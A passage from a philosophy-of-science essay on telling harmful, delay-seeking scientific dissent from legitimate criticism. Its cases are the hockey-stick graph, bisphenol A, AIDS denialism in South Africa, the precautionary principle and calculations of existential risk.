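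Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, attacked the graph. According to Biddle and Leuschner, their first paper, in 2003, relied on an incorrect version of the data. Their better-known criticism came from McIntyre and McKitrick (2005), in *Hockey sticks, principal components and spurious significance*. It concerned principal component analysis, a way of summarising many series of numbers as a few shared patterns. The method gives most weight to series that stray far from a baseline. Usually the baseline is each series' average over the whole period, but Mann's team had used its twentieth-century average. For a series with overall average *μ* and baseline *c*,

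average squared distance from baseline = variance + (*μ* − *c*)².

With the usual baseline, *c* equals *μ* and the last term disappears. With a twentieth-century baseline, that term is large for any series that stayed level for centuries and then rose or fell, so the method gives more weight to hockey-stick shapes. McIntyre and McKitrick applied the method to random series in which each value tends to resemble the one before, and the leading pattern was nearly always a hockey stick. They also reported that for the fifteenth century the method effectively selected a single North American species, the bristlecone pine, and that this part of the reconstruction was not statistically significant.

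Mann replied in *On Yet Another False Claim by McIntyre and McKitrick*, which he posted on the website RealClimate as "mike" (2005), that the hockey stick appears with either baseline and that his critics had lost it by keeping too few patterns. Biddle and Leuschner side with Mann. They think McIntyre and McKitrick broke a very basic standard by not making sure that the data they threw out were noise and not signal, and they say that Wahl and Ammann, who re-examined the reconstruction, confirmed the mistake. Huybers (2005) reproduced the critics' statistics and agreed that they had found a bias that exaggerated recent trends, but he questioned how they had applied the method themselves.

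Congress asked for an expert review. The National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) expressed high confidence that the last few decades of the twentieth century were warmer than any comparable period in the previous four hundred years. It called the same conclusion only "plausible" for the previous thousand years, and had even less confidence in the team's claims that the 1990s were probably the warmest decade and 1998 the warmest year. It also noted that later evidence had supported the team's basic conclusion, and that such reconstructions were not the main evidence for human-caused warming.

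Both sides claimed to have won. In *NAS Panel Report* (2006), a post on his blog Climate Audit, McIntyre wrote that the panel had conceded practically every criticism. He quoted its statements that the team's form of the analysis was "not recommended", that published uncertainties "have been underestimated" and that researchers should avoid certain bristlecone samples. He complained that the panel had then relied on other reconstructions that used the same trees. Biddle and Leuschner say that the review vindicated Mann's team. That is too generous to the team, because the panel rejected a method and weakened two conclusions, but McIntyre's account is no better as a guide to whether the recent warmth was unusual. The Republican congressman Joe Barton commissioned a second report from the statistician Edward Wegman, which sided with the critics. Biddle and Leuschner say that Wegman repeated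 the critics' conclusions uncritically, and a journal later retracted a related paper of his for plagiarism.

The National Research Council's review also makes it harder to say who broke a standard. Its reasons for caution included a lack of agreement about the best methods for testing reconstructions and choosing which natural records to include. McIntyre and McKitrick may still have made a plain error in discarding the pattern, but Mann's team had departed from the usual baseline. A reader in 2005 who wanted to condemn the side that had broken an established standard would have had trouble deciding which side that was.

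### How dissent can slow science down

Biddle and Leuschner think that the attacks on the graph harmed science, first by using up scientists' time. In June 2005 Barton, who chaired a powerful committee of the House of Representatives, wrote to Mann, Bradley and Hughes after reading about the criticisms in the *Wall Street Journal*. He demanded Mann's funding sources, computer code, research history and details of his work for the IPCC. Barton wrongly implied that he could compel an answer, and Mann spent a great deal of time replying and had to hire lawyers. Hearings followed in 2006. A bad argument in an obscure journal is much harder for scientists to ignore once senators and newspapers repeat it.

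The arguments went on for a long time. Mann, Zhang and colleagues (2008) published a new reconstruction using two methods in *Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations*. McIntyre and McKitrick (2009) objected in *Proxy inconsistency and other problems in millennial paleoclimate reconstructions* that the two results fell outside each other's margins of error between about 750 and 1100. Mann, Bradley and Hughes (2009) replied in *Reply to McIntyre and McKitrick* that the objection was invalid because they had already discussed the divergence and shown which method was more reliable.

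Biddle and Leuschner also suspect that fear leads scientists to avoid some subjects and understate their findings. In 2010, 250 scientists signed an open letter against political harassment of their colleagues, and some climate scientists have received death threats, though Biddle and Leuschner know of no evidence that the dissenting researchers were directly responsible. *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt* suggests that hostile criticism can also encourage bad intellectual habits in the people who face it. A scientist who has received several hostile requests for data may come to treat every request as an attack.

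In their *Submission to NAS Panel on Millennial Paleoclimate Reconstructions* (2006), McIntyre and McKitrick made their own complaint, about "pointless obstacles to replication" that held up anyone who tried to check the work. McIntyre said that when he was a reviewer for the IPCC, the researchers behind another reconstruction refused to tell him which sites they had used, and that the IPCC threatened to expel him if he asked again. The National Research Council agreed that better access to data would increase confidence in such studies.

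The dispute therefore probably did not harm knowledge on balance. Congress would probably not have asked for the National Research Council's review without the controversy, and Mann and colleagues made their 2008 reconstruction at the council's suggestion. Biddle and Leuschner accept that even poor research can be useful when it provokes discussion. Much of the harm they document came from the politicians who used the criticism, and Barton could have sent his letters even if all of McIntyre and McKitrick's calculations had been right.

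### Bisphenol A and broken conventions

Biddle and Leuschner take their idea of a standard from the philosopher Torsten Wilholt, who uses the example of bisphenol A, a chemical in polycarbonate plastic and the linings of food cans. Bisphenol A resembles the hormone oestrogen, and scientists disagree about whether small doses are harmful. Biddle and Leuschner cite a count by vom Saal and Hughes in *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A* (2005), in which 90 per cent of government-funded low-dose studies found an effect and no industry-funded ones did.

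Chance can't explain such a wide gap. If each of the industry's eleven studies had a 90 per cent chance of finding an effect, the probability that all eleven would miss it was about one in a hundred billion. But the count alone doesn't show which group was wrong. Industry laboratories may have run experiments that could not detect a real effect, or academic laboratories may have reported effects that weren't there.

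One reason to suspect the industry studies was their choice of animal. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) write in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* that the rat in one major study showed the relevant effects only at 50 micrograms or more of a potent synthetic oestrogen per kilogram of body weight a day. That is over a hundred times the dose in a contraceptive pill. A rat so insensitive to oestrogen probably won't respond to a weaker chemical that mimics it.

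A manufacturer could reply with Rudner's argument. If every scientist has to decide which error would be worse, industry scientists may worry more about false alarms, and calling them biased only expresses a preference for other values. Wilholt (2009), in *Bias and values in scientific research*, accepts that values enter all such research but argues that some of it is still defective as research. He calls research biased when it breaks a convention of its field, written or unwritten, in order to make a preferred result more likely. The convention need not be the only reasonable one, because its purpose is to let scientists rely on one another, much as drivers rely on everyone keeping to the same side of the road. A toxicologist who reads that a chemical had no effect on rats assumes that the researchers chose the rats in the accepted way. If they did not, the report misleads everyone who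 trusts it, whatever the researchers' values. In this case, experts convened by the US National Toxicology Program had stated that researchers should choose animals for their response to the kind of chemical under test, "not on convenience and familiarity".

Wilholt's idea is useful in disputes about delay because it shifts the question from motives to practice, which other experts can check. But the bisphenol A case doesn't fit it neatly. By Myers and colleagues' account, the experts wrote the rule down in response to research with insensitive animals, so it may not have been explicit when that research began. The industry studies also followed a different set of rules, Good Laboratory Practice, which covers matters such as record-keeping and animal care. The US government introduced these rules after a scandal over fraud at private testing laboratories. American and European regulators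 gave special weight to two industry studies that followed them, and much less to hundreds of academic studies that did not. Myers and colleagues object that a laboratory can keep perfect records of an experiment that could not have detected an effect.

Toxicologists also disagree about the facts, and each side can accuse the other of breaking a convention. Tyl, who directed several of the criticised studies, defended them in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009). *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards* rejects the charge about insensitive strains as "not valid" and states that the animals do respond to low doses of oestrogen. It adds that other laboratories, using more animals, could not reproduce a low-dose effect that vom Saal's group had found in mice. A recent review, *Impact of Bisphenol A and its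 alternatives on oocyte health*, traced eight low-dose studies through the US Food and Drug Administration's assessments. All eight had reported harm, but the agency set aside seven of them for reasons such as too few doses or too few animals. In *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (2024), Leist, Buettner and colleagues were still calling for criteria to decide which studies should count.

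Even an accepted convention may be a bad one. In *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, Ohnesorge (2020) gives the example of drug companies, which break no convention when they leave an estimated 95 per cent of first-phase trial results unpublished, although this makes harm harder to detect. Ohnesorge thinks conventions deserve only provisional acceptance until scientists can test them. Nineteenth-century physicists had to choose between mercury, air and alcohol for thermometers before they knew which was best, but they later found out by comparing them.

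Ohnesorge's point also suggests a simpler objection to the insensitive rat, that it would detect effects poorly even if every toxicologist used it. Scientists can check a test's sensitivity with a positive control, a substance already known to have the effect in question. Myers and colleagues describe two industry studies in which neither bisphenol A nor a powerful oestrogenic drug appeared to have any effect. If they are right, those studies could not show that bisphenol A was safe, and we can see this without settling a dispute about conventions.

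### Miller's three conditions

Miller (2021), in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, keeps the aim of Biddle and Leuschner's account but changes its conditions. He writes about normatively inappropriate dissent, meaning dissent that brings none of the benefits to knowledge that even mistaken dissent can bring. One of his reasons for a change is that people who deny the cause of AIDS or the safety of vaccines are working against the financial interests of drug companies, so the conditions about producers miss them. Miller would call dissent inappropriate if it fails any one of three requirements:

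- Political legitimacy: the process that produced the dissenting view, and any process by which a government adopted it, must be politically legitimate. Miller suggests that this could rule out massive lobbying and require that the people affected have a voice.
- Fairness: the risks that would follow from accepting the dissent must be distributed justly.
- Workable evidential thresholds: the standard of proof must allow researchers to make meaningful claims, and they must not knowingly set it so as to rule out certain results in advance.

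Miller uses statistical significance to illustrate the last requirement. Scientists commonly accept a result if a pattern at least as strong would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time without a real effect. A limit of 4.6 or 6 per cent would have worked as well, but at 45 per cent researchers would constantly mistake chance for discovery. Within the workable range, values can properly determine the choice. Using the 5 per cent rule in effect means presuming that a chemical is safe until someone shows otherwise, and Miller thinks that regulators may sometimes relax the limit to 7 per cent or reverse the presumption.

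His example of a rigged threshold concerns maize engineered to produce a toxin against rootworm. In a 2001 experiment, almost all the ladybirds that ate it were dead after eight days. In a later experiment, an industry researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the maize was safe for ladybirds. Stopping at seven days might have been acceptable if nobody had known about the earlier result.

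The other two requirements are harder to apply. Miller doesn't say which processes are legitimate or which distributions of risk are just, and leaves both to political debate. In a dispute about delay, the two sides are often already having that debate. And because failing one requirement is enough to make dissent inappropriate, a strict reading could rule out a company's dissent even if its research was excellent, because it lobbied heavily for that research. Miller answers a similar worry by arguing that scientific claims depend on value judgements made during research, so bad values make bad claims. That may be true of a choice such as which rat to use, but it is less convincing about lobbying that starts after the experiment has finished.

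It is harder to judge whether a risk is unfair when the two sides disagree about the risks themselves. Doctors thought withholding antiretroviral drugs exposed South Africans with HIV to an unfair risk. Those who denied that HIV causes AIDS thought the drugs caused the symptoms, so for them the unfair risk came from treatment. Miller proposes relying on whichever view is more likely to be knowledge, and judging this by inference to the best explanation, which here means asking what would best explain the experts' agreement. Experts may agree because they know something, but also for reasons unrelated to truth, by luck, or because someone has misled them all. Miller thinks knowledge is the best explanation when the experts mean the same things by their terms and share basic assumptions, when evidence from different methods supports the same conclusion, and when the agreement extends across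 people of different backgrounds, employers and politics.

Miller argues that the medical consensus on HIV passes this test, and that personal investment and political support better explain the dissent, though he doesn't give evidence for that explanation. He answers the objection that the same reasoning would have silenced Copernicus by arguing that neither side had knowledge at the time, even though Copernicus was right about the sun. The Church had kept alternatives from being heard, and Copernicus could not explain why the earth seems to stand still or why the stars don't appear to shift as it moves.

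### When a field has no settled standards

These accounts work best when decades of evidence support one side. Suppose instead that some biologists warn that a new kind of engineered organism could spread out of control and kill most of humanity. Other biologists find this far-fetched, and nobody has ever released such an organism.

The case meets Biddle and Leuschner's requirement of severe consequences, but it does so whether the doubters are careful or careless. Who bears which risk is less clear than with an ordinary pollutant. If the warning is wrong and governments ban the organism, its makers lose money and patients may lose a cure. If the warning is right and governments allow it, the makers die with everyone else. The makers still have a special reason to play down the danger, because they would collect most of the profit. The greatest difficulty is that the field has no established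 standards to break. The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so finding one missing doesn't show whether the doubters are helping or stalling.

Borrowing a standard from an older field may settle the dispute without argument. The 5 per cent rule, for instance, suits experiments that researchers can repeat, and it would put the burden of proof on the biologists giving the warning.

Miller's test for knowledge doesn't help much either. The biologists may not agree on what "out of control" means, most of their evidence may come from one or two kinds of model, and the few people who study the question may have trained together. By that test, neither side would know, as with Copernicus. Astronomers could leave the question open for a century, but a government has to decide whether to allow the release. It also has to take seriously the possibility that the people giving the warning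 are right but can't yet show it.

The requirement of workable thresholds for evidence holds up best because it doesn't depend on a consensus. A doubter who accepts only an actual outbreak as proof fails it, and so does someone who treats every failed attempt to make the organism spread as a sign of hidden danger, because no safe experiment could change either person's mind.

Positive controls can help here too. If the makers report that their safety tests found nothing, they can run the tests in a sealed site where they have released a harmless organism known to spread, and see whether the tests detect it. The developers of an AI system could plant a known fault and check whether their evaluators find it. A test that misses the planted fault gives little reassurance, and one that catches it gives more only about dangers that resemble that fault.

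## The view that no reliable test exists

In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), the philosophers de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that every test proposed so far for recognising ill-founded dissent is flawed. They agree that such dissent can intimidate scientists and mislead governments, but argue that people's distrust of science is the more important problem.

They say a test must reliably identify harmful dissent and must also "exclude scientific dissent that is actually legitimate" (quoted by Miller). It needs to do both, because a rule could meet the first condition by condemning every critic, or the second by condemning nobody. Their definition of normatively inappropriate dissent, which Miller later borrowed, makes such a test even harder to devise because it covers only dissent that does nothing to advance knowledge. McIntyre and McKitrick's attack on the hockey stick graph led to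 an expert review and a new reconstruction, so on a strict reading it wouldn't qualify, even if they were wrong about nearly everything.

### Six tests and their counter-examples

A rule against scientists with money at stake, which looks like the simplest test, would exclude prominent supporters of mainstream science along with the tobacco researchers, whose industry paid for much of the doubt about smoking. Furman, in a review of *The Fight against Doubt*, reports two examples from the book. Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the IPCC, had investments in alternative energy. Applying the rule only to dissenters would avoid excluding them, but it would hold the two sides to different standards and would not help in a dispute where neither side is yet the mainstream.

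Bad faith is hard to judge because scientists do research for many psychological reasons. Zamora Bonilla (2020), reviewing *The Fight Against Doubt*, relays the book's further point that a critic with disgraceful motives may provoke work that turns out well, and that nobody can predict this beforehand. Oreskes has proposed looking for bad faith together with a conflict of interest. Miller answers that Oreskes also accepts industry-funded science as valuable when researchers disclose their interests and submit to critical questioning. Oreskes's test then depends on whether researchers follow those norms, not on their motives.

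De Melo-Martín and Intemann also reject credentials as a reliable test. Relying on them would have wrongly excluded Nicholas Brown, who doubted a famous psychology finding while taking a part-time course, and wrongly accepted Peter Duesberg, the molecular biologist who denied that HIV causes AIDS.

The philosopher Helen Longino suggested looking at how dissenters respond to criticism, and held that dissent goes wrong when they ignore objections to their view. That fairly describes a manufacturer who always wants one more study. But somebody has to decide whether a reply is honest or evasive, and when the rest of the field may stop answering. In the hockey-stick dispute, both sides published replies for years, and each could have accused the other of not listening. Kirstin Borgerson defended Longino by separating the certainty needed for action from the certainty needed for knowledge. If governments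 could act before scientists had settled a question, companies would gain less by keeping it unsettled. Miller objects that scientists would still need to know when they may close a debate. Borgerson's proposal still seems sensible, because it weakens the motive for stalling without requiring anyone to identify who is stalling.

A rule that dissenters must share the field's standards has a similar weakness. Zamora Bonilla notes that researchers often agree on a standard only because its wording is broad, and disagree once they have to apply it. De Melo-Martín and Intemann point out that one group may see a signal where another sees noise, much as Mann and his critics differed over the tree rings. Miller thinks this objection does not apply to Wilholt's narrower idea of a standard, which concerns how much risk of error a field accepts. If toxicologists have set a limit of 5 per cent, others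 can check whether a study kept to it.

The remaining test, part of Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions, is whether the dissent protects an industry at the public's expense. Miller adopts de Melo-Martín and Intemann's objection that this test misses AIDS denial and doubts about vaccines, which hurt drug companies. They add that even climate denial is ambiguous, because it helps oil companies but hurts makers of alternative energy. Miller says the result depends on whether the producers produce a problem or a solution.

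Much of the strength of De Melo-Martín and Intemann's case comes from this variety. The claim that a vaccine causes autism has little in common with the claim that people aren't warming the planet, so one set of conditions is unlikely to fit both. *On allegations of invasive species denialism* also warns that critique can be hard to tell from denial, especially when it comes from scholars in another discipline, and that false accusations could further erode trust in scientists.

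### AIDS treatment in South Africa

De Melo-Martín and Intemann open their book with Thabo Mbeki, whose government delayed the treatment of AIDS. In 1999, under pressure to provide the antiretroviral drug AZT, Mbeki announced that it was toxic and that the government would not supply it. Trials had already shown that AZT helped patients and made mothers less likely to pass HIV to their babies, and researchers had documented its side effects. Mbeki then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. In 2000 he set up a presidential panel with equal numbers of mainstream scientists and AIDS denialists, which made a tiny minority look like half of a scientific debate.

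In a diplomatic letter that April, leaked to the Washington Post, Mbeki (2000) compared the pressure on dissident scientists to the apartheid authorities' silencing of people whose views they considered "dangerous and discredited". In July more than 5,000 scientists signed a declaration that HIV causes AIDS, as Sidley (2000) reported in *Mbeki dismisses "Durban declaration"*. Meanwhile the government restricted nevirapine, a drug that protects babies from infection, although South Africa could have had it free for five years. It also obstructed a $72 million grant to KwaZulu-Natal province.

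The usual figure for the cost is 330,000 lives. Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, reached it with a simple calculation for each year from 2000 to 2005:

lives lost = AIDS deaths × (share of patients the country could have treated − share it did treat).

In 2005, for instance, about 320,000 South Africans died of AIDS. The country was treating 23 per cent of the people who needed the drugs, and Chigwedere and colleagues judged that it could have reached 50 per cent, so they counted the remaining 27 per cent of deaths, or 86,400, as lives lost. Their total for the six years is 334,300, but it depends heavily on what level of treatment one thinks was feasible. If South Africa could have reached only 40 per cent by 2005, the total falls to 226,800, and at 70 per cent, roughly what Namibia achieved, it rises to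 503,300. Each lost life is a death that treatment would have postponed by an average of 6.7 years. They add some 35,000 babies whom nevirapine could have saved from infection.

Other methods give estimates of the same order of magnitude. According to AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*, Nattrass compared the country with the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy, and estimated 343,000 preventable deaths between 1999 and 2007. A later modelling study, *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, implies that a faster, more ambitious treatment programme would have prevented about 480,000 more adult deaths by 2014 than the actual one did.

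De Melo-Martín and Intemann see this as a failure of trust. Mbeki suspected mainstream scientists of at least implicit racism, so he gathered evidence for himself and consulted scientists outside the mainstream. If he had trusted the majority, Duesberg's theory would have made no difference. Events in neighbouring countries support this reading. Leaders in Botswana and Namibia could have read the same dissenting papers, yet by 2005 Botswana was treating 85 per cent of the patients who needed the drugs. Dissent alone was therefore not enough to cause the delay, but it may have been necessary, because without scientists like Duesberg, Mbeki would have found it harder to present his refusal as caution.

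Kowalenko (2015), in *Thabo Mbeki, postmodernism, and the consequences*, offers another explanation, that Mbeki's doubts came from a theory of science that erases the line between the scientific and the political. Project Syndicate's *The Tragic Cost of Being Unscientific* blames Mbeki for clinging to a minority view without allowing a fair test of it, not for considering it. That criticism is about how a leader handles dissent, so it can be made without judging the dissenters.

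A test for bad dissent would probably not have helped in South Africa. Mbeki would have had to accept it from people he distrusted, and he was already using one of the tests when he accused mainstream scientists of being salesmen for the drug industry.

### Trust as the remedy

If trust determines how much damage dissent does, a society can tolerate a lot of bad dissent as long as people have reason to trust mainstream science. De Melo-Martín and Intemann therefore want scientific institutions to deserve trust, by controlling malpractice, conflicts of interest and commercial pressure. They also want scientists to be open about value judgements where they can, to give the public ways to criticise them, and to draw on more varied methods and people. Openness has limits because scientists don't always notice their own values. Biologists once described the human egg as passively waiting for the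 sperm and overlooked its chemical activity, probably without conscious sexism.

The rest of their remedy is to be realistic about what science can settle. The US Food and Drug Administration found an emergency contraceptive, Plan B, safe and effective for females of all ages, but under-17s still needed a prescription until the courts intervened. Safety data could not settle whether girls should be able to buy it. When people oppose a policy because of their values, more evidence won't change their minds, and treating them as deniers misses what they are objecting to.

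Furman finds much of this convincing but thinks it underestimates how hard it is to see the values in technical work. Her example, from the philosopher Julian Reiss, is the consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods. Its compilers must decide how much weight to give each household. Suppose one household spends 1,000 dollars a month and its prices rise by 10 per cent, while another spends 4,000 and its prices rise by 2 per cent. Counting every dollar equally gives inflation of 3.6 per cent, and counting every household equally gives 6 per cent. The choice affects anyone whose pension follows the index, but only someone who knows how economists build such an index would think to ask about it. Compilers make similar choices about new goods, better goods and new shops. Publishing all these choices would satisfy a demand for transparency, but most readers would not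 understand the values behind the index any better.

This is a strong objection to relying on openness and public criticism. It is weaker if the scientific community is more varied, because an economist who worries about poor pensioners can notice the choice for them. But the public would still have to trust that economist, and Zamora Bonilla doubts that trust would return even if bad dissent disappeared. Furman has since argued, in *Emotions and Distrust in Science*, that distrust is partly emotional, because people who depend on science are often vulnerable and afraid of harm. In *Public engagement with science*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann are more cautious than they were about one popular way of building trust.

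Their remedy also assumes there is a mainstream to trust. As Furman (2016) notes in *Culpable Ignorance and Suppressed Disagreement in the Context of Evidence-Based Policy*, it is less clear what policymakers should do when scientists are divided, or when outsiders can't easily tell what most of them think. Both are likely with a new kind of catastrophic risk, and rebuilding trust could take longer than policymakers have to decide.

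### Whether an imperfect test can still be useful

Miller concedes that HIV denial does not refute Biddle and Leuschner, because their four conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Only useful dissent that met all four would refute them. Miller still thinks the conditions are much less useful because they miss such clear cases.

Zamora Bonilla objects to the search for strict conditions. He argues that people recognise most things by family resemblance, a loose set of shared features of which none is essential, and that they may judge dissent well enough in the same way. Experienced scientists no doubt often do. But Mbeki also judged by resemblance when he likened the scientific majority to apartheid's censors, and the resemblance misled him.

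How much error a test can have and still be acceptable depends on how people use its results. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), de Melo-Martín and Intemann called it "misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to policy. Targeting covers any attempt to discourage dissent, from rejecting a paper to publicising who paid for it. They feared that it would silence useful critics and provoke more of the harmful kind. They thought the real obstacle was a false belief that governments need a scientific consensus before they act, or that a consensus is enough to settle a policy, and they proposed to correct that belief through education.

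Nash (2018), in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science*, replies that targeting is sometimes the best option. *On the Political Costs of Scientific Dissent* (2019), Nash's thesis, illustrates this with León, who dislikes government interference but would weakly support a workplace smoking ban if he thought it extremely likely that second-hand smoke causes cancer. If he hears that experts are deeply divided, he will oppose the ban. Teaching him that governments may act without a consensus wouldn't change this, because he has been misled about how likely the danger is. Nash accepts that people will sometimes misjudge dissent, but argues that leaving it alone favours whoever can pay to be heard. One of Nash's examples is a 2006 American court ruling that permanently barred tobacco companies from misrepresenting facts about cigarettes, though the judge could rely on the industry's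 internal papers.

Leuschner has since taken a position between the two. She finds the worry about disqualifying good critics reasonable, but argues that somebody has to expose manufactured dissent, or nobody could identify harmful dissent. Exposure is a mild form of targeting, since the dissenter can still speak. Debating deniers in public also has dangers, and Aird (2025), in *On the Perils of Engaging*, is especially concerned about the effect on onlookers.

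The counter-examples to the six tests prove that each can go wrong, but not how often. Suppose a parliament hears 1,000 scientific objections, of which 50 are harmful, and uses a test that flags 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 10 per cent of the rest. It will flag 45 harmful objections and 95 useful ones. The test would be very poor grounds for silencing anyone, because about two-thirds of the objections it flagged would be useful. But it would help a committee decide which objections to examine first, since reading only the 140 flagged ones would uncover nearly all the harmful ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones for any of the six tests.

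## The view that warnings of catastrophe need sceptical testing

Most proposed tests for delay examine the people who object to a warning. Sceptics about catastrophe want the people who give warnings to be examined in the same way, because needless precautions, like needless delays, can kill people.

### The victims of precaution

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known version of this argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, governments should act against a possible harm without waiting for proof. Sunstein objected that almost any regulation creates possible harms of its own. A government that blocks a new drug because of its side effects leaves some patients untreated, and one that bans nuclear power may end up burning more coal. Taken literally, the principle would forbid both acting and not acting. Sunstein thought people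 overlook this because some dangers come to mind much more easily than others.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. In his view, the wealth and knowledge they gain along the way also protect them from dangers that nobody predicted. His argument fits the history of airbags well, but it gives little reassurance about a mistake that nobody would survive to correct. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that the benefits of cautious regulation depend on assumptions that may be false. One is that the opportunities lost through caution are minor, and another is that people can remove a hazard without creating a serious new one.

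Hansen and Tickner describe how American regulators handled such a conflict. In the late 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, react in the body to form chemicals that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, and no single substitute did everything they did. Regulators restricted nitrites rather than banning them. They ordered producers to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which hinders the harmful reaction. Within about a year nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the chemicals. The danger was real, although critics later listed nitrites among the great unfounded scares, and the regulators dealt with it well because they considered both risks.

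The philosopher Rupert Read, in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, denies that precaution is paralysing. He argues that staying at home forever to avoid traffic isn't cautious, because never exercising is also dangerous. In his view, people should take whichever course is safer on balance. This answers the charge of paralysis but concedes much of what Sunstein wanted, because someone must now compare the harms. Read thinks the comparison is easy when the benefit is small and the possible harm has no known limit. He adds that people who call climate models unreliable should want more caution, because an unreliable model may be underestimating the damage.

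In the same book, Sunstein proposed a similar "anti-catastrophe principle" for the worst dangers, provided that governments also count the costs of the precautions. He and Read therefore disagree less about catastrophes than about ordinary hazards, and for catastrophes the harder question is whether to believe the warning.

### A bet against disaster

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed many people in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted. The economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, challenged Ehrlich to a bet.

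Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought 200 dollars' worth of each at September 1980 prices. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in September 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for 576.07 dollars.

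The result is evidence against Ehrlich's forecast about metals, but much weaker evidence against his larger warning. Ten years is a short time, and metal prices depend on recessions as well as scarcity. When economists later reran the bet over every ten-year period since 1900, they found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. In 1995 he and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature. Simon refused because the trends measured the state of the environment, and he wanted to bet on how well people lived.

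Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, but people who expect a catastrophe often expect smaller signs of it first, and they can bet on those.

### When large stakes outweigh the evidence

A warning that rests on the size of the stakes is harder to test than a dated forecast, because its supporters can give up nearly all of the probability and keep the conclusion. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) starts from a future in which 10⁵² people could live happy lives. The blogger reckons that even if this number has only a 0.01 per cent chance of being right, 10⁴⁸ lives remain in expectation, so reducing the odds of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would still be worth 10²⁸ lives. A sceptic could hardly find enough evidence to lower that estimate to the point where the conclusion fails.

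The philosopher David Thorstad checks the numbers behind such claims on his blog, Reflective Altruism. In a series on exaggerated risks, he examined the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that climate change has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord based the figure partly on unpublished research, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change* (2022).

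Thorstad compared it with What We Owe the Future's *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a long report by John Halstead. Halstead thinks burning all the fossil fuels would most likely cause 7°C of warming, with a one in six chance of more than 9.5°C. He expects climate change to harm poor countries near the equator most, but considers the risk of human extinction negligible. The report doesn't refute Ord, who meant his figure to allow for dangers nobody has thought of, but it means Ord's defenders need to find a route to catastrophe that Halstead missed or underrated.

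Another series, Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, concerns how much good it would do to reduce such risks. It begins with a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supposed that the earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. At a hundred years each, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save

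10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million.

Thorstad first asks which risk has fallen. The figure of a hundred million is right only if the reduction applies to the risk over the whole billion years. Such a reduction sounds tiny but would be an enormous achievement. If the chance of extinction in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving all ten million centuries is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself ten million times. For that to reach even 10⁻⁸, *r* has to stay below about two in a million in every century.

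Most of what people do today affects the risk in this century. Suppose a project lowers this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ and leaves later centuries as dangerous as they were. Then

lives saved = reduction in risk × lives per century / risk per century.

With a billion lives per century and a risk of one in six, Ord's overall estimate for the present century, this comes to 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ × 6, or 60 lives. The number is so much smaller because, if humanity faces that risk every century, it can expect only about six more centuries after surviving this one, instead of ten million. Thorstad concludes that the more dangerous people think every century is, the less they should value a given reduction in one century's risk. He also corrects such estimates for the chance that future populations will be smaller than the earth could support.

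The figure of 60 depends on the risk staying high. Many people who worry about extinction think humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall and stay low. Thorstad broadly assumes this is false, and *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* explains that he defends the assumption in another paper. If he is wrong, and the risk in later centuries is only one in 100,000, the same project would save a million lives. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that the hypothesis matters even if it is improbable. If it has a 1 per cent chance of being true, the project would still save 10,000 lives in expectation, far more than 60.

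Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to assuming the 1 per cent probability without arguing for it. The largest estimates often require the risk to be very high now, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent this century, then to fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries and stay low for a million years or longer. Most detailed stories about the far future must have tiny probabilities, because they contradict one another and anyone can invent more of them. Thorstad invents one in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, to show that a future isn't worth planning for just because it would be dreadful.

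Chappell answered in the comments that he had only been explaining how expected value works, with 1 per cent as an illustration. Thorstad had called the arguments for a time of perils "inconclusive" in the paper Chappell was criticising, and Chappell is right that this isn't enough to dismiss the idea. With the numbers above, the hypothesis adds fewer than 60 lives only if its probability is below about 6 in 100,000, so a sceptic has to argue that it is extremely unlikely, not just unproven. But Thorstad is right that the probability needs its own argument, however large the stakes are. He has similar doubts about warnings over AI and engineered diseases.

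### Counting false alarms

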